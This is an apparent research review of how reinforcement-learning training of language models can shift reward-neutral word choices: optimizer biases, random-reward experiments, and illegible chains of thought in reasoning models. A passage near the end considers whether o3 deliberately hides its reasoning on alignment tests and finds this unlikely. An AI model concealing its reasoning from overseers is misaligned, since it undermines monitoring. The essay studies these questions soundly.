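A token's probability can change even when the expected update to its own logit is zero, because the softmax divides by a sum over the whole vocabulary. This can happen even with accurate sampling and no clipping. Suppose the model can write "So", "Thus" or "But" at some prefix, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that these words lead to average rewards of 1, 6/7 and 0. The average over all three is 0.6 + 0.3 × 6/7 = 6/7, which equals the average reward for "Thus". The table gives the expected changes from one small update, before multiplying by the learning rate.

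| Word | Reward | Change in logit | Change in probability | Change in probability, natural policy gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "So" | 1 | +0.086 | +0.026 | +0.086 |
| "Thus" | 6/7 | 0 | −0.013 | 0 |
| "But" | 0 | −0.086 | −0.013 | −0.086 |

The logit of "Thus" does not change because two effects cancel. A successful answer with "So" lowers it, and a failed answer with "But" raises it. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that penalising a token raises the other logits in proportion to their current probabilities, so a failure with "But" raises the logit of "So" twice as much as that of "Thus".

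The probability of "Thus" still falls. "So" is six times as probable as "But", so the rise in its logit increases the softmax's denominator by more than the fall in the logit of "But" reduces it. "Thus" loses as much probability as "But", whose reward is 0. If the rewards were instead 0 for "So", 1/7 for "Thus" and 1 for "But", the reward for "Thus" would still be average, but its probability would rise by 0.013. A token with an average reward tends to lose probability when the common tokens have high rewards and to gain it when the rare ones do.

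The logits move exactly as the gradient of expected reward requires, so none of this is an error in the gradient. "Thus" would also have lost probability eventually under any method that learns from these rewards, because the average reward rises above 6/7 as "So" becomes more common, and "Thus" is then worse than average.

The proof that the expected update is zero at every logit requires each token at the prefix to lead to the same average reward. A single token can be uncorrelated with reward even when this condition fails. In the example, if the rewards are read as success rates, answers with "Thus" succeed 6/7 of the time, and so do all the other answers taken together. Whether the model wrote "Thus" therefore gives no information about the outcome, but "So" and "But" lead to different average rewards.

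### Comparison with replicator dynamics

Under the natural policy gradient, "Thus" keeps its probability for the moment. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, trace the difference to a model from evolutionary game theory. In replicator dynamics, the share π(a) of a type in a population changes at the rate

π(a) A(a)

where A(a) is the type's payoff minus the population's average. A type with an average payoff keeps its share, whatever happens to the others. For the softmax policy gradient, the rate is

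π(a) [π(a) A(a) − Σ π(b)² A(b)]

Here only the first term in the bracket becomes zero when the payoff is average. The extra factors of probability appear because the gradient passes through the softmax. Hennes and colleagues skip that step and add each advantage directly to its logit. They prove that this is the same as applying the natural policy gradient at the network's output.

They also found that a useless action can distort learning about the others. They tested a player of matching pennies against an opponent who chose heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. Regret is the gap between the player's total reward and what the best single action would have earned. With softmax policy gradients, regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. When the researchers added a third action that always loses, regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds.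 Sampling noise did not cause this difference, because the player used exact expected payoffs.

When neural replicator dynamics is trained on sampled actions, it makes very large updates for rare ones, as the natural policy gradient does. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that this makes it noisier than the softmax policy gradient.

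A different modification does reinforce token choices that are uncorrelated with reward, as critics of uniform credit fear. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (Garg, Tosatto and colleagues, 2022) studies an update that adds R − b to the logit of the chosen action and leaves the other logits alone. In the running example, with "So" at 0.7, "Thus" at 0.3 and half the answers right, this update without a baseline would raise the logit of "So" by 0.35 on average and that of "Thus" by 0.15, so the more common word would become even more likely just because it is common. REINFORCE avoids this by also changing the logits of the words that the model did not choose.

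Garg and colleagues prove that when actions are equally good, a baseline below the reward pushes the policy away from equal probabilities, and a baseline above the reward pushes it towards them. This bias disappears when the baseline is the true average reward. They deliberately use a high baseline to move policies away from bad actions that have come to hold nearly all the probability.

### One set of weights for every prefix

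The calculations so far mostly treat the logits at each prefix as separate numbers. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026) describes this idealised case, in which a gradient step changes the logits only at prefixes that the rollouts visited. A real network computes the logits for all prefixes from the same weights.

In the last layer, the sharing is easy to follow. The network turns the prefix into a vector h, called the hidden state, and the logit of token a is the dot product of h with an output vector w(a) that belongs to the token. Reinforcing "Thus" at one prefix adds a multiple of h to the output vector of "Thus" and subtracts multiples of h from the others. At a second prefix with hidden state h′, the logits then change by

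(h · h′ / h · h) × (the change at the first prefix)

The more alike the two hidden states are, the more of the lesson carries over.

Suppose that "Thus" raises the success rate from 50% to 60% at one prefix, while at a second prefix the choice between "So" and "Thus" has no effect. The model starts with a probability of 0.3 for "Thus" at both prefixes, and the multiplier is 0.5. As in the earlier example without noise, 1,000 steps raise the probability of "Thus" to 0.92 at the first prefix. Half of that change in log-odds carries over to the second prefix, raising the probability of "Thus" there to 0.69.

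Chance alone has no preferred direction, but the shared weights raise the probability of "Thus" at the second prefix in every run. This is a bias by the definition in the first section, because the expected update changes the probability of a choice that has no effect on the reward. The gradient estimate is still correct, since changing the shared weights in this direction raises the expected reward through the first prefix. A better baseline or exact sampling would therefore not remove the effect, and larger batches would only make it easier to see. If "Thus" lowered the reward at the second prefix, the gradient from that prefix would counteract the increase, but when the word is neutral, only something like a KL penalty does.

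Raising one word's logit can also raise another's at the same prefix, because training changes the layers that compute h as well as the output vectors. Suppose "Therefore" is useful, "Thus" is neutral, and their output vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.6. If training moves h along the output vector of "Therefore" far enough to raise its logit by 1, the logit of "Thus" rises by 0.6. A neutral word can gain steadily in this way because its output vector is similar to a useful word's.

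*The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) argues that other tokens in a training batch can help set the direction in which a token's probability moves, even against its own advantage. This coupling was strongest between occurrences of the same token at positions where the model's prediction was uncertain. Hidden states were generally similar across pairs of tokens, and more so when the tokens were the same. A choice like "So" or "Thus" fits that description well, so a preference that raises reward in one place should spread to other places where the model chooses between the same words. The coupling also lets updates from right and wrong answers cancel when the word doesn't affect reward anywhere.

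The re-tokenization study measured how much an update can change when the same text is tokenized differently. Most strings have several possible tokenizations; for example, a model can write "The" as one token or as "T" followed by "he". The researchers computed an update from a batch of rollouts, then recomputed it after splitting one randomly chosen token per rollout in two, which left the text and rewards unchanged. For a small Qwen2.5 model learning three-digit addition, the split affected about one token in 25 and moved the update about 56% as far as using a different batch would have. The model probably rarely writes the split versions, which would give them large scores, so ordinary variation in wording may affect updates less.

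### Measuring effects across tokens

In *Token Hidden Reward*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) estimate how reinforcing or penalising each token affects the probability of the right answers in its group. For a pair of tokens, the effect is the dot product of their hidden states multiplied by the similarity of their prediction errors, which are their scores on the logits. A token's hidden reward is the sum of these effects over all the tokens in the right answers, with the sign reversed if the token comes from a wrong answer.

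In a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, most tokens had a hidden reward near zero, and a small minority had much larger values. Right and wrong answers both contained tokens with positive and negative values. So when GRPO reinforced some tokens in right answers, it made right answers less likely, even though those tokens had a positive advantage.

About 90% of the tokens with large hidden rewards were also among those where the model's entropy was highest. The two groups overlap because prediction errors are tiny where the model is nearly certain and large where it chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Because the errors are large at such choices, a lucky answer can change the model's wording elsewhere.

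Deng and colleagues then trained three Qwen2.5 models with the advantage set to zero for all but the influential minority of tokens. Average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks was about the same as with ordinary GRPO: 10.9% against GRPO's 10.0% for the smallest model, 34.8% with both methods for the middle one, and 43.3% against 42.7% for the largest. Giving extra weight to tokens that favour right answers raised the largest model's average to 46.8%, although some of the benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems.

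These results make it plausible that a small number of uncertain tokens accounts for most of the learning. They don't show that neutral words become more common, because hidden reward measures the effect on correct answers as a whole, and the theory behind it treats each hidden state as freely adjustable. The method could also introduce a bias. "Thus", which has probability 0.3, has a larger prediction error than "So", which has probability 0.7, so it is more likely to pass the threshold. If only "Thus" passed at a prefix where the average advantage is +0.4, the expected update to its logit would be 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.7 = +0.084 instead of zero.

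### Adam and lopsided gradients

Adam and its variant AdamW, the usual optimizers for language models, keep two running averages for each weight: m, of recent gradients, and v, of their squares. The step is

Δθ = α m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A running average such as m is linear, so averaging many gradients with a mean of zero gives zero. The division by √v is not linear. A large gradient immediately enlarges v and so shrinks its own step, while small gradients go through almost at full size. If a gradient is usually small and positive but occasionally large and negative, its average can be zero and the average step still positive.

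Neutral choices produce such gradients. For example, if a prompt has a 10% success rate, a group of eight answers usually contains one right answer or none. When it contains exactly one, the gradient on the logit of "So" depends on which word that answer contains.

| Word in the right answer | Frequency | Average gradient on "So" | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "So" | 70% | +0.033 | +0.023 |
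| "Thus" | 30% | −0.077 | −0.023 |

Plain REINFORCE gradient steps cancel out because the rarer word gets a larger gradient. Sign descent, an extreme version of Adam's rescaling, ignores that difference in size and moves each weight by a fixed amount in the direction of its gradient. In these groups, it would raise "So" 64% of the time, lower it 30% of the time, and leave it unchanged the rest of the time, when all eight answers contain the same word.

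Adam's effect is far weaker, because v averages over many steps. A rough formula for the average step, in units of the learning rate, is

−½ (1 − β₂) × (average cubed gradient) / (average squared gradient)^(3/2)

where 1 − β₂ is the share of the newest gradient in v. At a success rate of 10%, the push towards "So" is about 0.03% of a typical step if β₂ is 0.999 and between 1% and 2% if β₂ is 0.95. It would take about nine million steps to outgrow the random walk at the higher value and a few thousand at the lower one. At a success rate of 90%, the push has the same size but favours "Thus". Averaging over more prompts makes the gradient less lopsided and weakens the push further.

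#### Evidence from rare tokens

Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, analyses the same mechanism in ordinary next-token training. A rare token gets a small downward gradient on most steps and a large upward one when it appears in the data. Plain gradient descent settles where the token's probability equals its frequency. RMSProp, which is Adam without m, settles below it, because the upward step arrives just when v is largest. For a token that appears at regular intervals, the ratio of probability to frequency is approximately

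κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1))

where κ is the number of steps between appearances multiplied by 1 − β₂. The ratio is 0.975 when κ is 0.1, 0.77 when it is 1, and 0.03 when it is 10. A lower learning rate does not change the ratio, because it shrinks the upward and downward steps equally.

Kar tested this on a small language model trained on artificial data with known probabilities. When trained using Adam with β₂ at 0.95, the model typically gave the rarest tokens about 7% of their true frequency. With β₂ at 0.999, the error was too small to distinguish from the effect of incomplete training. When tokens appeared at random intervals, the bias at high κ was larger than the formula predicts. Two modified versions of Adam whose v does not shrink between a token's appearances had almost no bias.

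This is good evidence for the mechanism, but only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. The data were synthetic, and Kar leaves open whether the effect is measurable in large models. Next-token training also has a correct frequency for each token, whereas reinforcement learning sets no correct frequency for a neutral choice.

The closest match is a prefix where the average advantage is positive, such as one where the model succeeds 90% of the time and the group mean is 0.5. A rare word there gets a large upward gradient when the model writes it and, on average, small downward ones when it writes something else, so Adam should make the word rarer. Adam should make it more common where the average advantage is negative. Both effects fit the gap in entropy that Jin and colleagues found between positive-only and negative-only training, but telling how much of that gap Adam explains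 would require comparing optimizers.

#### Training without Adam

Trainers may be able to avoid this bias without losing much performance. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained three models with GRPO and found that plain gradient descent, with a much higher learning rate, did about as well as AdamW. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks, with answers of up to about 8,000 tokens.

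| Model | AdamW | Plain gradient descent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.5 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.2 | 56.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.6 | 29.6 |

They had expected this partly because √v varied about 22 times less across weights than in supervised training. That comparison is little evidence about neutral wording, because it uses absolute sizes, while Adam responds to relative ones. The bias also depends on how one weight's gradient varies over time, not on differences between weights.

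### Momentum

The running average m, known as momentum, spreads each gradient over many steps. With the usual coefficient of 0.9, a batch contributes 10% of its gradient immediately, 9% at the next step, then 8.1%, and so on, adding up to 100%. Momentum by itself therefore creates no bias. A batch that favors "Thus" by chance takes effect over a few dozen steps instead of one.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that the accumulated momentum pointed in almost the same direction as the next gradient in supervised training (cosine similarity 0.997) but was nearly orthogonal to it in reinforcement learning (−0.007). Much of the momentum in reinforcement learning is therefore probably noise from earlier batches.

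*When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (Wang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless reports gains from much larger momentum coefficients. On a 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy after 150 steps was 44.2% without momentum, 44.3% at 0.9 and 46.1% at 1 − 10⁻⁹. At the last setting, each update gives nearly equal weight to every gradient since the start of training. Over 150 updates, the first batch then has about 5.6 times as much influence as it would without momentum, and the last batch has 1/150 as much. If the noise stays the same size, a neutral choice drifts about 40% further than without momentum at the same learning rate, and chance in the early batches contributes most. Wang and colleagues also found training more stable on a smaller model when they combined larger coefficients with half the learning rate. By the same calculation, halving the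 rate would make the drift about 30% smaller than without momentum at the full rate.

Momentum interferes with clipping. When a token's ratio passes the limit, the clip sets the token's current gradient to zero but leaves the momentum m unchanged. Fontana and colleagues show that AdamW can then keep moving the policy in the old direction while the trainer reuses the same batch. Suppose a trainer makes 16 updates on one batch, with a momentum coefficient of 0.9 and no initial momentum. Four equal gradients raise the probability of "Thus" from 0.300 to 0.361, just past the limit of 0.36. Even if every later gradient is zero, the remaining 12 updates raise the probability to about 0.53.

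In practice, wrong answers containing "Thus" would still lower its probability once it had passed the limit, so the overshoot would be smaller. Overshooting is as likely downwards as upwards when the initial push came from chance. But overshooting leaves more tokens outside the clipping range, where the clip's own bias against rare words applies.

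## Language models trained on random rewards

When a phrase becomes more common during ordinary training, it is hard to tell whether it helped the model earn rewards or spread through one of these side effects. Random rewards rule out the first explanation, because nothing the model writes can affect a reward decided by a coin flip. Every token choice is then independent of reward, so a change that recurs across runs must come from the training procedure.

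Assigning rewards by coin flip also removes several of the biases described in earlier sections. The average advantage is zero at every prefix, and it stays zero when divided by the answer's length or multiplied by a mismatch between sampler and trainer. Mao and colleagues prove that the expected gradient is zero for any fixed set of responses, whichever distribution produced them. Swapping the 0s and 1s in a group reverses every advantage, and the swapped rewards are exactly as likely as the originals, so the gradients cancel on average. The same symmetry removes most of the skew in the gradients that Adam can turn into a bias.

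The main remaining influences are clipping, any penalty terms and the second-order effects of noise. Training on random rewards isolates these influences but doesn't test the others. For example, a model that doesn't change under random rewards could still learn to produce filler through division by length once the rewards are real.

### Large gains in Qwen models

The best-known result comes from *Spurious Rewards* (2025), in which Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems. Random rewards raised its accuracy by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for rewards for correct answers.

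| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
| --- | --- |
| True answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Correct format only | 13.8 |

The random reward is the only one of the flawed rewards that cleanly tests whether training can reinforce token choices uncorrelated with reward. Mao and colleagues point out that a format reward depends on what the model wrote, and that rewarding incorrect answers requires a program that can recognise correct ones. Under either of these rewards, some token choices are correlated with the reward, and training reinforces them in the usual way.

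Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python-like code that it never runs. During training with spurious rewards, the share of answers in this style also rose, from 65% to over 90%. Shao and colleagues attribute the rise to the clipping bias. According to the Interconnects post, code use correlated with MATH-500 accuracy over the course of training. On this account, accuracy rose because the model used a helpful style of reasoning more often.

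The shift toward code-style answers is probably too small to explain the whole gain of 21.4 points. The share of code-style answers rose by 25 to 35 percentage points. If accuracy within each style had stayed the same, code-style answers would have had to be 61 to 86 points more accurate than the rest to produce that gain.

By contrast, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy rewards. The gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of 30 harder competition problems.

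### Gains with and without clipping

Oertell and colleagues compared four algorithms by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards. Two of them, RLOO and REBEL, do not clip. RLOO is REINFORCE with the mean reward of the other rollouts as its baseline, and REBEL approximates the natural policy gradient by solving a regression problem. Both left accuracy roughly flat under random rewards and raised it under true ones. PPO and GRPO, which do clip, changed accuracy considerably under random rewards, but not in a consistent direction. GRPO improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another.

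This contrast suggests that the cause is something PPO and GRPO share, and clipping is the obvious candidate. But two seeds gave opposite results, which looks more like chance than bias. The two-armed bandit from the clipping section is better evidence of a bias. GRPO moved towards the arm that was more likely at the start, and the task has no language, benchmark or memorised answers that could explain the result. However, we can't infer from it how large the effect is in a language model.

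Chen and colleagues tested the role of clipping directly by training models on coin-flip rewards with and without it, using the settings of the original experiment. Accuracy on MATH-500 often rose in the unclipped runs and sometimes fell in the clipped ones. The distilled Llama model's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps without clipping, before its gradients exploded. It made comparable gains with clipping.

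Clipping is therefore not necessary for a gain. It also never took effect in a set of 55 runs by Mao and colleagues, because no token's probability ratio left the clipping range. One of those runs used random rewards and still raised accuracy on arithmetic problems from 16.0% to 85.5%. Mao and colleagues also note that the original study's appendix reports occasional high-scoring runs without clipping.

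These results weaken the case that clipping explains the gains in accuracy, but it could still explain the changes in style. In Chen and colleagues' runs, clipping reversed the trend in entropy, while accuracy could rise with or without it.

### Memorised test problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attribute the gains to test problems in the model's original training data. They gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and asked for the rest. The table shows how often a model reproduced the missing text exactly.

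| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.0% on the newer LiveMathBench. This is strong evidence that the model had seen much of MATH-500. It is also consistent with the gains disappearing on AIME 2025, although harder problems might have reduced them anyway.

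To test whether random rewards help on unseen problems, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of each kind and tested it on another 300. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance. Random rewards made training unstable, and any gains were small and faded as the number of steps rose from five to ten. Rewards that favoured wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

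They conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the MATH-500 result. But unlike MATH-500, the new problems often have long decimal answers, which depend more on careful calculation than on choosing a method. A model could fail to improve on them because they require a different skill, even if memorisation played no part in its earlier gains.

Contamination also does not explain how random rewards could bring out memorised answers. Wu and colleagues attribute this to clipping. Memorised answers consist mostly of very likely tokens, which the upper clipping limit cannot constrain, while tokens in the ten-step problems often have probabilities near 0.5. Gains in unclipped runs count against the clipping part of their account.

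In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorisation inside Qwen by swapping and altering its internal activity. They traced the retrieval of stored answers to the middle layers and found that later layers adapt to the retrieved signal. According to Mao and colleagues, the paper also reports smaller gains on LiveMathBench and tentatively attributes them to better formatting or to abilities that the model had not been using.

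Another result in Wu and colleagues' paper suggests formatting as an explanation for the gain. Qwen's base models do much worse when a question is put in the official chat template, which they did not see in their original training. Most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain on MATH-500 only brought it up to the accuracy it already had without the template. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign of memorization, but it would also happen if the model could already solve the problems and training only undid the template's effect.

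### Stronger models

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already good at the task. In their experiments, the distilled Llama model and the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model QwQ improved steadily early in training, even on old AIME problems, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy moved like a random walk over 20 passes through the same problems. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains on an easier training set.

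The smaller Qwen model may also have seen the test problems, but it didn't improve, which suggests that contamination alone is not enough to produce a gain. Contamination may still play a part. Chen and colleagues report that the distilled Llama's base model and its teacher both show signs of contamination on MATH-500.

Their theoretical explanation counts how much credit right answers lose when coin flips replace true rewards. In a group of G rollouts with n right answers, true rewards would give the right answers a total advantage (before division by the standard deviation) of

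n(G − n) / G

When n of the G answers in a group are right, the loss under coin-flip rewards has an average of n(G − n) / G and a variance of n(G − n) / (4G). For a group of 16, the average loss is 4 when eight answers are right and 1.75 when 14 are. Chen and colleagues conclude that coin-flip rewards do less damage to stronger models, which are therefore more likely to improve.

The formula supports only part of that conclusion. The average loss equals the entire advantage that true rewards would have given, so the remaining advantage averages zero whatever the model's accuracy. A loss of 1.75 out of 1.75 leaves the same zero as a loss of 4 out of 4. The formula is also symmetric, so a group with two right answers loses as much as one with 14. The variance does help explain why strong models have steadier training curves, but not why those curves would rise. The standard deviation of the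 right answers' total advantage is 1 with eight right answers and 0.66 with 14.

### The same rollouts, two different models

Mao and colleagues tested whether the quality of the answers a model is trained on determines whether it gains. If so, two models trained on the same answers should gain equally. The test used two checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pre-training, which mostly used web text, and one from early in mid-training, after five billion more tokens of a more selective and task-focused mixture.

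With its weights frozen, each checkpoint wrote four answers to each of 500 arithmetic word problems. The researchers then trained both checkpoints on each set of answers with identical coin-flip rewards, using no clipping, importance weights or penalty for drifting from the starting model. They tested the trained models on 200 other problems and repeated the experiment 16 times.

| Who wrote the answers | Who learned from them | Starting accuracy | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
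| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training checkpoint | Pre-training checkpoint | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pre-training checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pre-training checkpoint | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

In the last row, 13 of the 16 runs ended above their starting accuracy and two ended below it, so the mean does not depend on one lucky run. The runs used no clipping, so clipping cannot have caused the gain. The gain is also unlikely to come from recalling particular memorised answers, since the researchers generated the problems from templates, although mid-training did include similar arithmetic exercises. The same wrong answers were rewarded by chance for both learners, so the quality of the answers cannot explain why one learner gained more than the other.

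The difference between the two learners is less certain. With the mid-training checkpoint's answers, the mid-training learner gained more in 11 of 16 pairs, which could easily happen by chance. Of six statistical tests planned in advance, only one remained significant after correction for multiple testing. It showed that with the pre-training checkpoint's answers, the mid-training learner changed more than the other learner, counting changes in either direction.

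The result also depends on how the scoring program extracts an answer. The pre-training checkpoint often solved a problem, then invented another question and answered that too, and the program could pick up a number from the second answer. When the researchers cut each response off at the next invented question, training on the mid-training checkpoint's answers lowered the pre-training checkpoint's accuracy from 41.5% to an average of 21.2%, and raised the mid-training checkpoint's from 14.5% to an average of 39.3%. The mid-training checkpoint improved under both scoring rules.

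Mao and colleagues attribute the contrast to reachability, their term for how far and how readily a model can improve from its current state under given training conditions. This explanation correctly focuses on the starting model rather than the reward, but reachability is mostly a name for the difference between the checkpoints and doesn't explain the mechanism behind it.

Random rewards could raise average accuracy even without a bias in the gradient. A model with 13.5% accuracy can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain up to 86.5, so its average accuracy can rise even if noise moves its habits equally far in helpful and harmful directions. The average probability of "Thus" rose slightly in the random walk in much the same way. From a higher starting accuracy, the same noise can lower the average. The scores with the cut-off fit this pattern, since the checkpoint that started at 41.5%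 fell and the one that started at 14.5% rose. But the checkpoints also differ in many other ways, so the pattern alone cannot establish that this mechanism caused the changes.

### The prompts used in training

Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy changed by more than ten points in 16 of 32 runs on a later OLMo-2 checkpoint. When the whole prompt was random, no run changed that much. Only four of the 16 large changes were improvements, and mean accuracy with the instruction fell from 20.5% to 17.5%.

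*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) compared training on narrow and broad sets of prompts, with random rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved when it trained on 100 mathematics problems. When it trained on 10,000 general chat prompts, it improved little on one mathematics benchmark and declined on another. The two sets differ in size as well as subject, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of breadth.

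Clay and colleagues suggest that narrow training reinforces correct answers that were already likely, because a model produces its likeliest responses most often and random rewards therefore fall on them most often. This repeats the argument from Skinner's loop. Frequency alone cannot explain the improvement, because the expected update is zero however common a response is, so clipping or noise would also have to contribute.

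### Average runs and best runs

When rewards are random, a remarkable score in the best run is weak evidence of a systematic effect. Mao and colleagues trained 12 mid-training checkpoints of OLMo-2 on their own answers, with eight seeds per checkpoint. They published the scores, so readers can compare the best run at each checkpoint with all 96 runs.

| Measure, averaged over 12 checkpoints | Accuracy |
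| --- | --- |
| Before training | 18.5% |
| After training, mean of eight runs | 22.2% |
| After training, best of eight runs | 56.0% |

Of the 96 runs, 40 ended above their checkpoint's starting score, 55 ended below it, and one matched it. The mean still rose because some of the gains were very large, and the best runs gained ten times as much as the average run. The mean change varied by checkpoint, from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8.

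The best score also depends on how many runs the researchers try. At the last of these checkpoints, the best of the first eight runs reached 23.5%. With 24 more runs, the best reached 78.0%, but the mean of all 32 was 14.0%, below the starting accuracy of 20.5%. Random rewards usually made the model worse at arithmetic, but anyone who saw only the best run would conclude that they had improved it.

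Choosing when to stop training creates the same problem. Of the 96 runs, 35 reached at least 50% accuracy at one of the scheduled tests, but only 15 of those were still at or above 50% at the end. Picking a run or a stopping point by its test score brings back information about correctness that the random reward had removed. Mao and colleagues calculate that a choice among eight runs conveys at most three bits, but one bit is enough to choose between an excellent model and a useless one.

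### Changes in behaviour and changes in accuracy

Accuracy can also change because the model presents its answers differently. In Mao and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, the model was instructed to write its final answer on a separate line with a special marker, but the main scoring program also accepted other formats. All 15 runs that ended at 50% or above under this lenient scoring fell below 50% when only answers in the requested format counted, and 11 of them scored zero. In a related experiment, a model scored 86.5% without ever writing the marker, so training had not made it better at following the instruction.

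A single accuracy score depends at least on how often the model finds the right number and whether the grading program recognises it. Random rewards can change either one. A lasting change in answer format is still drift, because the rewards gave the model no reason to prefer one format to another, but it is weak evidence of a change in mathematical ability.

The rise in code-style reasoning is more relevant than the accuracy gains to whether training can reinforce wording that is uncorrelated with reward. The random rewards were independent of whether an answer used code, yet the model came to use it more often. If clipping caused the rise, it should recur in most clipped runs and be weaker or absent in unclipped ones. If chance caused it, the share of code-style answers should rise in some runs and fall in others. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to count how often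 the model uses code in every run, including those in which accuracy did not improve.

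## Strange and useless wording in models' reasoning

Reasoning models write long chains of thought before their final answer, which contain thousands of word choices that hardly affect the reward. If drift happens in practice, it should show up there. Some of this text has become very odd.

The best-known examples come from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. One passage contains the words "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade", and others repeat "disclaim" or "overshadow" ten times or more. 1a3orn (2025) notes in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* that "marinade" is 8,344 times as frequent in o3's reasoning about science puzzles as in ordinary human text.

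Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, gave difficult science questions to 14 models and graded how legible their reasoning was. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then returned to coherent prose for the final answer. Anthropic's Claude models were much more legible. DeepSeek-V3, from which DeepSeek trained R1 and R1-Zero, almost never wrote illegible text, which suggests that reinforcement learning caused the illegibility. Reasoning was less legible on harder questions and late in long answers.

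Other people have read hundreds of answers from similar open models and found illegible text much less often, so the rate may depend on the questions or on how a provider runs the model. The legibility of Claude's reasoning is also hard to interpret because Anthropic reportedly trained some earlier Claude models partly on the reasoning text itself. Those models don't show what happens when training rewards only the answer.

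The o3 examples have a similar complication. According to *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research saw o3's reasoning at several stages of training. He thinks the reasoning is hard to read most likely because of a later stage of supervised safety training. Unusual vocabulary was already spreading during the earlier reinforcement learning, but the extreme repetition seems to have come afterwards. The most striking passages are therefore weak evidence about policy-gradient training.

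### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that the wording drifts by chance. The reward doesn't favour ordinary wording over odd wording, and without a KL penalty nothing keeps the style close to the starting model's.

Another explanation, which Caleb Biddulph proposes in *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, is that training may keep text that once accompanied success even after the model no longer needs it, much as evolution leaves vestigial organs. A third possibility is that the odd text helps the model compute its answer. A fourth is that training was unstable, for example because the temperature was too high or because the sampler and trainer assigned different probabilities to the same tokens.

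| Explanation | Across random seeds | With larger batches | When the text is removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance drift | Different odd words in each run | Less odd text | Little or no loss of accuracy |
| Vestigial reasoning | Similar text, if the same text helped early on | About as much | Little or no loss |
| Help with computation | Similar benefit, perhaps from different words | As much or more | Clear loss |
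| Unstable training | Onset varies between runs | Less, if noisy gradients are the cause | No loss, perhaps a gain |

None of the experiments below varies the batch size, so that column remains untested.

Chance alone poorly explains o3's vocabulary. An 8,344-fold increase in a rare word is a change of about 9 in log-odds. In the running example, chance takes about 3,800 steps to move the log-odds of "Thus" by 1. Moving it by 9 would take about 81 times as long, or 310,000 steps, and longer still for a rare word or a habit spread over many prompts. These step counts don't carry over to a real network, and human text is an imperfect baseline for a model's reasoning, but the gap is very large.

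1a3orn also considers deliberate concealment and finds it unlikely. On tests of alignment, where o3 would have had the most reason to hide its thoughts, it used "marinade" slightly less often than on the science puzzles, though still 6,943 times as often as in human text.

1a3orn describes the weaker of two versions of vestigial reasoning, comparing a model to an athlete who wins while wearing red socks and keeps wearing them. If a model happens to repeat a word after good reasoning and the answer is right, training reinforces the repetition too. But the same repetition also follows good reasoning in answers that fail, so the expected update is zero unless one of the biases described in earlier sections applies.

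The stronger version doesn't require bias. Suppose "Thus" is useful early in training, so its probability rises to 0.92, as in the earlier example. If the model then learns to find the answer equally well without the word, "Thus" is no longer correlated with reward. Its expected update becomes zero, so its probability stays near 0.92.

Biddulph cites evidence for the first half of this explanation. Andy Arditi and colleagues trained models to judge loan applications by a hidden rule about one attribute of the applicant, such as income. Training tended to make the model mention the attribute more often if mentioning it initially correlated with correct decisions, and less often if it correlated with wrong ones.

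### Gibberish in successful answers

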